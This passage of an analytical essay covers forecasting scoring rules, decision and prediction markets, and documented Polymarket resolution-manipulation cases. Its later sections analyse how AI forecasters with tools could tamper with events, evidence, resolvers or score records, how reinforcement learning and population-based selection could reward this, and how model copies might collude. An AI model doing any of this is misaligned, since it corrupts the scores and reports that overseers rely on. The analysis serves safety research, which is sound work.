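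Chen and colleagues designed this for decision markets, in which experts take turns revising the forecasts and each earns the improvement in the score. Such markets can reward an expert for misreporting even if the expert has no interest in making outcomes easier to predict. Suppose a manager is choosing between two software developers, and the market's forecasts of finishing on time are 60% for A and 80% for B. An expert thinks the right figures are 70% and 80%. If the expert reports honestly, the manager hires B and the expert earns nothing, because B's forecast was already correct. If the expert instead raises A's forecast to 70% and lowers B's below that, the manager hires A and the expert earns the reward for correcting A's forecast. Under the Brier score, that reward is only 0.01 on average, but the manager ends up with a developer who is ten percentage points less likely to finish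 on time.

Chen and colleagues prove that forecasters have a strict incentive to be honest about every action only if every action has a positive probability of being chosen, since a forecast about an action that is never taken can't be tested. If the funder backs the less promising project only 1% of the time, the multiplier is 100, and the possible payments grow without limit as the probability approaches zero. A budget therefore sets a minimum probability. With a budget of 20 and a maximum payment of 1 per action before the multiplier, each action needs a probability of at least 5%. Ten actions at 5% take up half the total probability, and the decision-maker can give the other half to the favourite, which then has a 55% chance.

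The method also depends on the manager keeping a promise to risk hiring the slower developer. Once the forecasts are in, the manager will want to break it and hire the better one, and Chen and colleagues write that taking that risk deliberately "is simply not credible behavior". Such a promise is even harder to keep if one of the actions could kill people. Hudson adds that human decision-makers may not know the exact probability that they will choose each action, and that training an AI on very unlikely actions would take enormous amounts of data.

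### Giving the forecaster a share in the result

Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, let the decision-maker always take the recommended action. The forecaster names the best action and states its expected value to the decision-maker, and its reward rises with the value that results. In a simple version, a forecaster that reports an expected value of *m* receives

m × u − m²/2

where *u* is the actual value, and all expected values are positive. This is like buying *m* shares in the project. Each share pays *u*, and the price of an additional share rises with the number already bought, from 0 to *m*. The forecaster does best to keep buying until the next share costs as much as it expects a share to pay, which reveals the expected value. Owning shares also gives it a reason to recommend the best project. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the forecaster expects 0.125 for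 recommending project 1 honestly and 0.02 for project 2.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a rule that always rewards the best recommendation cannot also give the forecaster a strict incentive to reveal anything about the recommended action's outcomes except their expected value. Suppose a project is certain to be worth 0.5. The forecaster could just as well describe it as a coin toss between 0 and 1, which has the same average, even though the difference would matter to a funder who wants to avoid disasters.

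Any reward for more detail would give the forecaster an incentive to recommend predictable actions. Suppose the best action has ten equally likely outcomes and another action is certain to lead to a bad one. On a version of the Brier score with a maximum of 1, an honest forecast scores 0.1 on average for the first action and 1 for the second. Boeken and colleagues propose adding a small accuracy score to the decision-maker's payoff. This avoids the problem only if the expected payoffs of any two actions are assumed to differ by at least some minimum amount. Oesterheld and Conitzer want the forecaster to be honest whatever it believes, even if it believes two actions are almost equally good.

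Hudson objects that people find it hard to specify how much they value every outcome. The outcome might also change their values or their ability to report them, so an oracle could earn a high reward by recommending an action that makes the funder easy to please. However, the funder only has to rate the outcome that happens, which may be easier than comparing long lists of probabilities for several actions.

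### A contest between two forecasters

Hudson's joint scoring rules use at least two forecasters and score each one on its lead over the others:

score of forecaster *i* = its own proper score − the average proper score of its rivals

The proper score can be any symmetric, strictly proper rule, such as the log score. The contest is zero-sum, so the forecasters' scores always add up to zero. If project 2 is easier to predict, choosing it raises every forecaster's proper score but leaves their leads over one another unchanged, so an honest forecaster no longer benefits from steering the funder towards it.

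The funder also needs a rule for when forecasters disagree. In Hudson's main version, the funder uses only the most favourable forecast for each action and takes the action with the best one. The table shows how this works in a contest that uses the log score, when forecasters A and B both know that the true probabilities are 0.5 and 0.2.

| A's forecasts for projects 1 and 2 | B's forecasts | Project funded | A's expected lead |
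|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.2 | 0.5 and 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.5 and 0.2 | 1 | −0.511 |
| 0.5 and 0.9 | 0.5 and 0.2 | 2 | −1.363 |
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.1 and 0.2 | 2 | 0 |

In the second row, A can no longer keep the funder from choosing project 1, because B's honest forecast is enough to get it chosen. In the third row, A gets a bad project funded by overstating its prospects, and the inaccurate forecast then lowers A's score. In the last row, both forecasters deceive the funder, but this cannot last if each pursues its own score. B could change its forecast for project 1 to 0.5, which would get that project funded and give B an expected lead of 0.511.

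By Hudson's theorem, this holds in general if all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium, meaning no forecaster can improve its expected score by changing only its own report. There may be other equilibria, but in all of them the decision-maker takes the best action and every forecast for that action is honest.

The proof starts from the fact that every forecaster expects exactly zero in equilibrium. An honest forecaster's proper score is at least as good on average as any rival's, whichever action the decision-maker takes, so each forecaster can secure an expected lead of at least zero. The leads add up to zero, so nobody can expect more than that. Any false forecast that leads to a worse action or misdescribes the best one would break this balance:

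- Suppose somebody's exaggerated forecast makes an action look better than the best action really is. The decision-maker takes an action on the strength of such a forecast. A rival can report the truth about that action without changing the decision, since only the most favourable forecast counts, and so expects a positive lead.
- Suppose nobody exaggerates in this way, but somebody understates the best action. A rival can report the truth about it, which gets the action chosen, and again expects a positive lead.

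Hudson also proves that any symmetric scoring rule with these properties must be zero-sum, and concludes that such incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

A decision-maker who doesn't want to ignore the less favourable forecasts can average all of them instead. With two forecasters, this also works if the decision-maker's preferences satisfy a standard consistency condition, but with three it can fail. Suppose two projects have chances of success of 0.6 and 0.55, and all three forecasters report 0 for the better project and 0.55 for the other. One forecaster acting alone can raise the first average only to 0.33 or lower the second only to 0.37, so the decision-maker still chooses the worse project. Two forecasters acting together could expose the lie and gain from it. Hudson's preprint proves that averaging works for any number of forecasters if groups of them can cooperate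 like this. Another solution is to pick one forecaster at random and follow its forecasts.

Forecasts for actions that the decision-maker does not take can still be false, though a rival can cause some large errors to be penalized. If A says that project 2 has no chance, B can report 0.51 for it and get it funded. Under the log score, A then faces a 20% chance of an infinite penalty. Under the Brier score, B's expected penalty for exaggerating is larger than A's for the false zero, so B may leave A's forecast unchallenged.

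If the decision-maker wants honest forecasts for more than one action, it can choose at random among the actions it considers acceptable. It never has to risk a disastrous action, as it does in Chen and colleagues' method. Hudson also considers always taking an action on which the forecasters disagree, if there is one. In theory, this makes the forecasters honest about every action, but the slightest error in one forecast would make the choice more or less random.

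The list of actions has to be detailed, because a forecast can influence any choice that the list leaves open. In Hudson's example, a diner asks only which restaurant to visit, so the forecast can still affect which meal they order. A detailed list can be very long, but the decision-maker can split it in half, ask what would happen if the search continued in each half, and repeat with the better half. A thousand actions take about ten comparisons. Alternatively, a forecaster can first predict which action the decision-maker will choose. The decision-maker then needs only one comparison, between that action and all the others together.

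### Hudson's experiments

Hudson tested the contest in a small simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A neural network with random settings determined the true probabilities. The decision-maker had randomly generated preferences and was more likely to choose actions that looked better. Hudson deliberately let the forecasting model learn during training from its influence on that choice.

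The first experiment compared three ways of training the model with a log score. One used the ordinary score. Another scored the model against a frozen copy that made identical forecasts. The third scored two forecasts from the same model against each other, using dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to make the forecasts differ.

The model with the ordinary score became the most accurate about whichever action the decision-maker took, because it steered the decision-maker towards predictable actions. Its accuracy over all eight actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. In both contests, accuracy and results kept improving, and the differences from ordinary training were statistically significant.

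The second experiment started with a model that had already learned to steer the decision, and tested whether more training would remove the steering. Competing against an identical copy had almost the same effect as stopping the gradient through the decision, the method that Oesterheld and colleagues describe for single forecasts. This makes sense, because a model that always ties with its rival has a lead of zero on every action, so it gains nothing by changing the decision and can only improve its accuracy. The dropout contest removed the steering faster than stopping the gradient did and led to better decisions. Hudson only speculates about why, suggesting in the preprint that the model was exposed to a wider range of actions, and in the published paper that small differences between the forecasts gave the more accurate forecaster an incentive to get its action chosen.

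Hudson repeated the tests with averaged forecasts, the Brier score, more than two forecasters, training on historical data first, and a decision-maker that considered only the better half of the actions. None of these changed the results much. But the simulation is weak evidence about a capable oracle. The competing forecasts came from a single model that could only forecast, and the decision-maker sometimes took worse actions, whereas the main theorem assumes that it always takes the one that looks best. If an ordinary training program is the only source of steering, stopping the gradient is simpler than running a contest. No change to the gradient would prevent an oracle from searching for the report with the best expected score, so the contest would matter more for an oracle that does this.

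### Forecasters with different knowledge or other interests

The theorem also assumes that all the forecasters hold the same beliefs. Suppose A knows the true probabilities and B knows nothing, so B reports 0.5 for both projects, and the funder averages the forecasts. If A honestly reports 0.5 and 0.2, the averages are 0.5 and 0.35, so the funder backs project 1 and A ties with B. If A instead reports 0.1 for project 1, the averages are 0.3 and 0.35, so the funder backs project 2, where A's expected lead over B is −0.500 + 0.693 = 0.193. B's expected log score is the same for every project, so subtracting it from A's score doesn't remove A's incentive to steer the funder's choice.

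Using only the most favourable forecasts does not solve the problem either. Suppose B believes 0.4 for project 1 and 0.45 for project 2. If A is honest, the funder backs project 1, where A's expected lead is 0.020. If A claims 0.3 for project 1, the funder relies on B's forecasts and backs project 2, where A's expected lead is 0.138. A gains by steering the funder towards the project on which B is more badly mistaken.

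Hudson leaves the case of private information open, but considers it less worrying when both forecasters are part of the same model. A funder with two forecasters could also give them different jobs. The first recommends a project and receives a reward proportional to the value of the result. The second forecasts what will happen if the funder follows the recommendation, and receives an ordinary proper score. The second forecaster cannot change the decision, so both have reason to be honest even if their beliefs differ. However, this method again requires somebody to put a value on the result, and the recommendation uses only what the first forecaster knows.

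Two copies of one model know mostly the same things, but they might find it easier to collude. If both understate project 1, each expects a score of zero, the same as if both were honest. The chance to gain 0.511 by breaking the agreement should stop them. But if a copy expects the other to make the same report as it does, it expects a score of zero whatever it reports, so the score gives it no reason to be honest. The proof rules this case out by assuming that the rival's forecasts are fixed.

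A forecaster may also care which action the decision-maker takes. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) models experts who attach their own value to each decision and its outcome, a possibility that Chen and colleagues set aside. In Hudson's contest, A could get project 2 funded by reporting 0.51 for it, which would lower A's expected score by about 0.205. A would lie if it valued that decision more than the lost score. Builders could multiply all the scores so that the loss outweighed A's interest in the decision, but they would need to know how large that interest was.

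The contest can also create a motive for sabotage if a forecaster can affect the projects. If A reported 0.01 for project 1 and then wrecked it, A would outscore an honest rival by 0.683.

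## Prediction markets: interference with events and with their resolution

A forecaster that predicts a project will fail can make its forecast accurate by sabotaging the project. It can earn the same score by leaving the project alone and falsifying the report of how it went. The Brier and log scores are the same in both cases because they depend only on the stated probability and the recorded outcome. In prediction markets, where people trade on events such as elections, wars and the weather, there have been several cases in which someone with money at stake may have changed the recorded outcome.

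### Four places to interfere

Take a forecaster that has predicted a win for the sitting mayor and wants the question to resolve that way. It can act on any of four things:

1. The event. It persuades her opponent's supporters to stay at home, and she wins.
2. The evidence. It alters the vote count that the resolver will read.
3. The resolver. It bribes, threatens or outvotes whoever makes the official decision.
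4. The score record. It edits the database of forecasts and scores, so the resolver's decision no longer matters.

Interfering with the event makes the forecast true, but the other three methods only cause it to be scored as true. The forecaster then gets a perfect score even if its readers have a false forecast.

A forecaster can interfere with the event and still report honestly. If it knows it will swing the election and reports a probability of 1, it is stating its belief. Strict propriety still holds for that report, but the proof doesn't cover how the forecaster became so sure.

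### What a forced result is worth

A forecaster that forces a "yes" and reports 1 scores 0, the best possible score under both the Brier and the log score. If it leaves the event alone and reports its belief *q*, its expected score is G(q). Interference raises its expected score by −G(q), which is q(1 − q) under the Brier score and the entropy H(q) under the log score. At *q* = 0.5, the gains are 0.25 and 0.693.

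Multiplying the score to pay for more research multiplies the gains from interference by the same factor. The forecaster interferes if the gain outweighs the expense and the risk of getting caught. At $1,000 a point, a forecaster who gives the event a probability of 0.5 would spend up to $250 to force the result under the Brier score and up to $693 under the log score.

The table compares a forced result with honest research, using the signal that is right 80% of the time.

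| Belief beforehand | Brier gain, forced result | Brier gain, 80% signal | Log gain, forced result | Log gain, 80% signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.090 | 0.693 | 0.193 |
| 0.7 | 0.210 | 0.067 | 0.611 | 0.164 |
| 0.9 | 0.090 | 0.015 | 0.325 | 0.073 |

A forecaster gains most from forcing a result when the question is most uncertain. Forcing the result also never gains the forecaster less than researching the same question, because research can at best make the forecaster certain, which earns the same score of 0 as forcing the result.

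This comparison assumes complete control. A forecaster that can only raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.8 gains 0.09 under the Brier score, the same as from the 80% signal. A slight influence adds most to the score when the forecaster is already fairly sure. Raising the probability by five percentage points gains 0.0025 when it starts at 0.5 and 0.0425 when it starts at 0.9.

Locking reports in early reduces the gain from interference that the forecaster did not foresee. If it has filed an honest report of 0.5 and cannot change it, forcing the result gains nothing under the Brier score, since 0.5 scores −0.25 either way. With a filed report of 0.7, forcing a "yes" still raises the expected score by 0.12. Locking does not help if the forecaster expects to be able to interfere, because it will report 1 from the start.

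### Why long shots attract manipulators

In the simplest prediction market, traders buy a contract that pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. The price serves as the crowd's probability of the event. *Designing Markets for Prediction* (Chen and Pennock, 2010) describes how to build such a market from a proper scoring rule. As in a decision market, each trader earns the improvement in the score over the previous trader's forecast, so the sponsor pays only the difference between the last score and the first.

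When a prediction market uses the log score and starts two outcomes at a probability of 0.5 each, its sponsor can lose at most 0.693 times the scale of the score. A lone trader who forces the result can win that full amount, so the money the sponsor offers for information can also reward interference.

A manipulator can gain more from forcing an event when other traders bet against it. Suppose the crowd gives an event a 1% chance and a forecaster agrees. Forcing the event would improve the forecaster's Brier score by only 0.0099 on average, but it would give the forecaster a lead of 0.98 over the crowd. In a market, a contract bought for one cent pays a hundred times its price if the event happens. Markets, and forecasting sites that score people against the crowd, therefore reward manipulators most for making unlikely events happen or appear to happen.

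### Rewarding only what the sponsor wants

In *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (2009), Shi, Conitzer and Guo looked for mechanisms that avoid rewarding harmful interference. Their examples are a market on whether a terrorist attack will happen, which could encourage terrorism, and a company's internal market on whether a product will launch successfully, which could encourage sabotage.

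In Shi and colleagues' model, a principal, such as the company, prefers some outcomes to others, and the forecasters can take actions that affect the outcome. As *Designing Markets for Daily Deals* (2013) explains, the principal only observes what happens and pays, and does not use the forecasts to choose between options. A mechanism is principal-aligned if it gives nobody an incentive to make things worse for the principal. Shi and colleagues characterise all the proper scoring rules with this property.

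For a product that either succeeds or fails, the condition is that *G* never falls as the probability of success, *q*, rises. A forecaster then cannot improve its expected score by lowering *q*. The ordinary Brier score does not meet this condition, since a forecaster that gives the product an even chance gains 0.25 by making sure it fails. Adding 1 to the score whenever the product succeeds changes *G* to *q*², which rises as *q* goes from 0 to 1, so the same forecaster would lose 0.25 by making sure the product fails.

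Under the log score, no fixed bonus always removes the incentive to make failure more likely, because the score's *G* falls infinitely steeply near zero. With a bonus of 1, a forecaster still gains by doing so if it gives the product less than about a 27% chance of success. A bonus of 5 lowers that threshold to about 0.7%.

When there are three or more outcomes, alignment also limits the detail a scoring rule can elicit. Suppose two probability distributions are equally good for the company but one has a higher expected score. A forecaster would then have reason to bring about the higher-scoring one even if this harmed the company slightly. An aligned rule must therefore give both the same expected score, so the forecaster has no strict incentive to reveal which one they believe. Oesterheld and Conitzer's rules for recommending actions have the same limitation.

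Alignment is also expensive when there are many forecasters. Suppose a company runs a shared market using the Brier score with the success bonus, and a trader lowers the probability of success from 0.8 to 0.5. The trader earns 0.39 if the product fails and loses 0.21 if it succeeds, so the trader again has an incentive to sabotage it. The company can avoid this by scoring each employee separately, but then it has to pay each of them. Shi and colleagues prove that any principal-aligned mechanism with *n* forecasters must, in the worst case, pay roughly *n* times as much as one that is not aligned.

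To compare the mechanisms fairly, we need to measure how strongly each rewards information. In an erratum to the paper (2009), Shi and colleagues say that a rule provides incentive *c* if no constant dummy report guarantees a forecaster an expected payment within *c* of the best possible. Both versions of the Brier score provide an incentive of 0.25, because always reporting 0.5 gives an expected payment at most 0.25 below the best possible. At $100 a point, fifty employees scored separately with the bonus could receive $5,000 in total if the product succeeds. In a shared market with the ordinary Brier score and a starting probability of 0.5, the company would pay at most $25 however many employees traded, although some traders could lose money.

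The company must also know which outcomes it prefers. Shi and colleagues extend their model to cases where the principal's preferences are uncertain or the forecasters can take only certain actions, and find a similar overpayment. A public market on a war has a more basic problem, because its traders may want different sides to win.

Even a perfectly aligned rule addresses only interference with the event, not with its resolution. If an employee can fake the sales figures so that a failed launch counts as a success, the bonus makes the fraud more profitable. An employee who starts with a belief of 0.5 gains 0.75, three times as much as under the ordinary Brier score.

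### A minerals deal that nobody had signed

Polymarket is a platform where people bet on public events with cryptocurrency or dollars. It writes rules for each question, and if traders dispute a result, holders of a digital token called UMA vote on it. Holders with more tokens have more votes.

In March 2025, Polymarket users could bet on whether Donald Trump would secure a rare-earth minerals agreement with Ukraine by the end of the month. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over resolving disputed $7 million Trump-Ukraine market* reports that the $7 million market closed as a "yes" on 25 March, although nobody had confirmed a deal. A large token holder had voted "yes". Boorghani's *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker*, a repost of a CoinDesk report, says this holder had about 1.3 million tokens, one of the five largest stakes in the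 voting system.

Malwa (2025) reported in CoinDesk that Polymarket conceded the market had resolved too soon, but denied that this was a "market failure" and refused refunds. The early resolution and the large holder's vote are well documented, but the holder's motive is not. Many users suspected manipulation, although Malwa found that nobody seemed to have made a large profit. The evidence would look much the same if the holder had misread the news.

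The Wall Street Journal's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes* gives stronger evidence that the voting system is vulnerable. Its May 2026 analysis linked at least 60% of UMA voters active over the previous year to Polymarket accounts. At least one voter had money on the disputed bet in more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five. The ten largest wallets held over half the votes in most disputes. This doesn't prove that anyone voted dishonestly, and a spokesman for the foundation that oversees UMA said it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation. Polymarket said only 0.2% of its contracts lead to a UMA vote.

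UMA fines voters who side with the minority, which is meant to push them towards the correct answer. However, the fine depends on how other people vote, not on what happened. A voter who knows that nobody has signed a deal, but expects the majority to vote "yes", avoids the fine by voting "yes".

### A war map and a thermometer

An honest resolver can still reach the wrong result if the evidence is false. In November 2025 Polymarket ran a market on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad by the 15th. Traders had wagered $1.3 million, according to investingLive (2025). The market's rules counted the town's station as captured if any part of a particular intersection was red on a map by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a think tank in Washington. Any later loss of control would not count, so a brief change to the map could be enough to decide the result.

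404 Media reports that the map briefly showed a false Russian advance, which appeared shortly before 10:48 UTC on 15 November and vanished after the bet resolved. ISW (2025) confirmed that somebody had made an "unauthorized and unapproved edit", which it removed before the next day's work began. ISW dated the edit to the night of 15–16 November, Washington time, which conflicts with the time 404 Media gives.

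Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* says that ISW removed an employee and that a few traders stood to profit by up to 33,000%. At that rate, their contracts cost about 0.3 cents each. ISW has acknowledged the false edit. The allegation that somebody made the edit to win the bet rests mainly on the timing and the size of the possible profit.

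A similar suspicion arose in April 2026 over a temperature sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport, which determined the outcome of Polymarket bets on Paris's highest temperature each day. DL News reports that the readings spiked sharply on the evenings of 6 and 15 April. On 15 April, one anonymous user who had bet on a high of 22 °C won $21,398, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and meteorologists concluded that the rise could not have been natural. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that betting volumes were more than double those of other daily Paris temperature contracts that month.

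Météo-France, the national weather service, inspected the station and filed a police complaint for tampering. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, CNN) reports that a French weather association suspected a betting scam. The physical findings make tampering likely, but they do not identify the culprit or show that the winning traders were involved. Newswav notes that a popular theory that somebody used a hairdryer is unverified. If it were true, the equipment would have cost very little compared with the winnings.

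### Threats against a reporter

A market may also be resolved using a news report. On 10 March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, a military correspondent for the *Times of Israel*, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground outside Beit Shemesh, near Jerusalem, and harmed nobody. Polymarket had a question on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. Intercepted missiles would not count under Polymarket's rule, quoted in Slashdot's *Polymarket Gamblers Threaten To Kill Journalist Over Iran Missile Story*, so people who had bet on "no" wanted Fabian to change his story. The sum at stake was $14 million, according to Calcalist's *How a $14 million Polymarket bet turned an Israeli war reporter into a target*.

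In *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill me*, Fabian (2026) described the death threats that followed. The Washington Post (2026) reviewed messages sent to him, including one that gave him 90 minutes to "update the lie", and reported that he had at least considered revising the article. He refused to change it. This attempt is much better documented than those in Ukraine and Paris because the people making it had to tell Fabian what they wanted.

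Disputes over large sums also arise when nobody has tampered with the evidence or pressured the resolver. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei’s Time of Death Debated* (2026) describes a market with more than $115 million in bets on whether Ali Khamenei would be out as Iran's supreme leader by 28 February. Payouts stalled while traders argued about the timing of the attack. A badly worded deadline can cause this kind of dispute.

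### Elections and the cost of getting caught

Elections give traders more scope to change the event itself. In NPR's *Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related cases* (2026), Rajiv Sethi, an economist who studies prediction markets, says that election markets can become self-fulfilling because beliefs about who will win affect elections. A trader could therefore buy contracts on a candidate to push up the price, hoping that the apparent lead attracts support.

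Most of the specific conduct NPR describes does not interfere with the event being predicted. Campaign staff used private polls to bet on their own candidates and made thousands of dollars, and Polymarket's rival Kalshi banned and fined several candidates who had bet on themselves. Betting on the basis of a private poll may break the law, but it does not change the result, and it can make the market price more accurate. A candidate who bets on losing and then campaigns badly would be interfering with the event, but nobody could tell this from the score alone, because a well-informed pollster could earn the same score.

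Polymarket says it has investigated dozens of bets related to the November 2026 midterm elections. Its 16-person team gets hundreds of automatic alerts a day, and a person familiar with the cases told NPR that at least two had gone to the federal regulator. The head of the team says it has always been able to identify suspects. Kalshi has a system for blocking campaign staff, but one staffer showed NPR records of trades that had got past it.

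Surveillance deters interference by raising its expected cost, so penalties must be very large if the detection rate is low. If investigators caught one manipulator in ten and confiscated the winnings, the fine would also have to exceed about $193,000 to make a prize of $21,398 unprofitable on average, assuming the tampering itself cost nothing.

An easier remedy may be to use evidence that is harder to falsify. If the temperature question had used the median of three stations, heating one sensor could not have pushed the result above the higher of the other two readings. The Myrnohrad question could have required the intersection to stay red through several daily updates, which would have given ISW time to remove the false edit.

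## AI forecasters that could tamper with resolution

Whoever altered the war map or heated the thermometer probably wanted to win money. An AI forecaster has no use for money, but its developers adjust it until it scores well, and a false resolution can raise its score as much as good research can. To tamper, the forecaster also needs access to the event, the evidence, the resolver or the score record. Its access depends on which questions it answers, what tools it has and who resolves the questions.

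### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | What the forecaster could interfere with | Could training reinforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Questions already resolved, no tools | Nothing | No |
| Live questions, no tools | The event, the evidence or the resolver, but only through people who read the forecast | Yes, if the method credits a forecast for its effects |
| Live questions, agent with tools | All four, depending on its permissions | Yes, if the method reinforces every step that led to a good score |
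| Live questions resolved by another AI | The resolver, through what that AI reads, as well as anything open above | Yes, under the same conditions |

When developers train a forecaster on questions about past events, such as who won a mayoral election in 2023, the training program reads the outcome from a file. A forecaster that can only return a number cannot change the event or the file. A forecaster with tools may be able to access the score record and the outcome. Looking up the outcome would be cheating, but it would not change how the question resolved.

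On questions that have not yet resolved, a forecaster without tools can affect the world only through its readers. Its forecast might start a bank run, or it might sway a resolver who has read it when the evidence is unclear. Developers can prevent both by sealing the forecasts until the questions resolve. If they publish the forecasts before then, retraining with the outcomes held fixed does not reward a forecast for its effects, but a program that tries different forecasts and reinforces the best-scoring ones does reward those effects.

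An agent that can send messages, edit public pages or run programs may be able to reach all four points. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts tasks many times and the steps in high-scoring attempts become more likely. This training would reinforce both a useful search and a threat to the resolver if each led to a good score. The agent would not have to plan beyond the current question, because tampering with a question's resolution improves its score on that same question.

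Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that occurs, but training can involve enough attempts for rare behaviour to occur. If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of tampering in each attempt and makes ten attempts at each of 1,499 questions, the chance that it tampers at least once is about 78%. All ten attempts at the affected question would be scored against the altered outcome, but only the forecast from the attempt that tampered would take the change into account, so it would probably get the best score.

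Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that the problem grows with the number of tools, because evaluators have to check each tool and each pair of tools that an agent can combine. If every pair matters, five tools give 15 things to check and twenty give 210. Evaluators who can manage three checks per tool would cover everything with five tools but only 29% with twenty. A proper score doesn't check what the agent did with its tools. Wang and Huang also conjecture that sufficiently capable agents move from exploiting gaps in an evaluation to damaging the evaluation itself. Their argument is theoretical and depends on how many pairs of tools really interact.

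In Bosse and colleagues' benchmark, an agent searched the web and saved its findings, and a model with no tools then stated a probability based on them in a single step. They did this to test newer models on the same evidence, but it also means that the agent, which can act, is not the part being scored. Developers who trained the agent and the model together on the final score would lose that protection.

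The same benchmark used AI agents to resolve its questions. Three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up each result, and a fourth running on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 settled the 131 questions on which they disagreed. An expert who checked 100 resolutions found four errors. Two questions had been given the wrong answer, and two should have been cancelled because the permitted sources had not published the data. Gemini 3 Pro tended to trust search snippets without checking whether the question's rules allowed the source. A forecaster that could get a false statement into search results might change a resolution without contacting the resolver.

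Gemini 3 Pro also gave the best forecasts in the benchmark, with an average Brier score of −0.134 against −0.149 for GPT-5. Newer models generally did better, so this is not evidence that it favoured its own forecasts. But a model that misreads a kind of announcement when forecasting may misread it again when resolving the question, and so get a good score for a mistaken forecast. The resolvers' disagreements suggest that similar systems make similar judgements. The two agents with identical instructions disagreed with each other on 70 questions, while each disagreed with the differently instructed agent on at least 100.

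### Past questions and a learned aim

Training on past questions scores a forecaster's reports against outcomes that are already recorded. Interfering with future events can't change those outcomes, so this training neither directly rewards nor discourages a tendency to interfere.

Forecasters with quite different aims can behave identically on past questions. A truthful forecaster reports the probability that its evidence supports. A score-seeking forecaster does whatever it expects to earn the best score, which on past questions means reporting that same probability. No amount of training on these questions would distinguish the two. If the developers later gave both forecasters tools and live questions, the score-seeking one would have a reason to tamper with how the questions resolve.

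*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of failure goal misgeneralization, in which a model pursues an unintended goal that leads to good performance in training but bad performance later. This can happen even if the score measures exactly what the developers want during training, so a better scoring rule would not necessarily prevent it.

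There is little evidence of goal misgeneralization in current models. Uuk and colleagues assessed only one study of it and doubted that the behaviour in that study qualified. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a clear example of a simpler failure. A model trained to detect pneumonia from labelled X-rays had partly learned to recognise which hospital took them, because some hospitals had more cases. It did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Training on fixed records can therefore teach a model something its developers did not intend, but using a shortcut like this is very different from aiming to score well. Researchers have begun to test directly whether models seek reward.

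### Krueger's experiment on hidden incentives

Training on live data can also reward a learner for making later questions easier. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested which training methods lead learners to exploit their influence over later questions. They call an incentive hidden if some behaviour would improve the score but the training method does not lead learners to adopt it. They consider training on stored data a common way to hide incentives, but one that may be brittle if developers do not understand what could reveal them.

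Their first test is a prediction task. In each round, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for that round is 0 for each. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly 0 in the next round. If both numbers have a variance of 1, always predicting 0 for both gives an average total squared error of 2 per round. Always predicting 0 for the first number and just over 0.5 for the second gives about 1.25, because this adds 0.25 to the error on the second number but removes the error of 1 on the first. A learner passes the test if it does not use this strategy.

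The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting raises the current round's reward by 0.5 but lowers the next round's by 1. A learner that always cooperates gets 0 per round, and one that always defects gets −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the learners to maximise only the current reward, so the intended behaviour is to defect. A learner that mostly cooperates has found that cooperating increases later rewards, which its training was supposed to hide.

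| Training method | Did learners exploit their influence? |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Almost never, in either test |
| Population-based training | Often in both tests, with large populations and frequent selection |
| A second learning program on top of the first | Yes in the dilemma, if it judged more than one round at a time |
| Q-learning, which estimates the value of each move | In 10 of 30 runs of the dilemma |

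Population-based training runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, with some settings randomly changed. Each learner still adjusts itself only for the current round, but the selection step compares learners after their earlier choices have taken effect. A learner that has been cooperating faces an easier round than one that has been defecting, so it is more likely to be kept and copied.

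Q-learning has no selection step. Krueger and colleagues attribute its failures to the learner's tendency to repeat its last action. It mostly cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, and defects after defecting, which earns −0.5. These experiences can cancel out the immediate advantage of defecting. The failures persisted when the researchers extended the runs from 3,000 rounds to 50,000, but without a specially chosen starting point, the learner always came to defect.

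The researchers also built a toy news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network predicted which article each user would click, and its choice of top article affected users' interests and whether they came back. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed the users faster and altered their interests more. The service typically ended up with a single type of user after a few hundred steps. Users drift in this simulation by design, so the relevant result is the extra drift under population-based training, which appeared only among learners with an accuracy above 60%.

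One remedy was to rotate the learners through separate copies of the task, so that any benefit from changing a copy went to the next learner. This reduced exploitation in the two small tests to nearly the level of ordinary training, although cooperation still reached 20% in some runs with ten learners and selection after every round. It prevented all the Q-learning failures. It did not help in the news service, probably because the copies diverged and each required different predictions.

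These learners were tiny, and the researchers built the opportunity for influence into every task, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often a modern forecaster would interfere. But it shows that two training methods can use the same score and produce opposite behaviour. A developer that ran twenty forecasters on live questions for a year and kept the four best would be adding a selection step like the one in population-based training, even if it had trained each forecaster safely. Rotation would work for forecasts about twenty separate towns, but not for a national election, because there is only one. It also wouldn't discourage a forecaster from tampering with its current question, because that forecaster would still get the benefit.

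### Interference with scoring in other tasks

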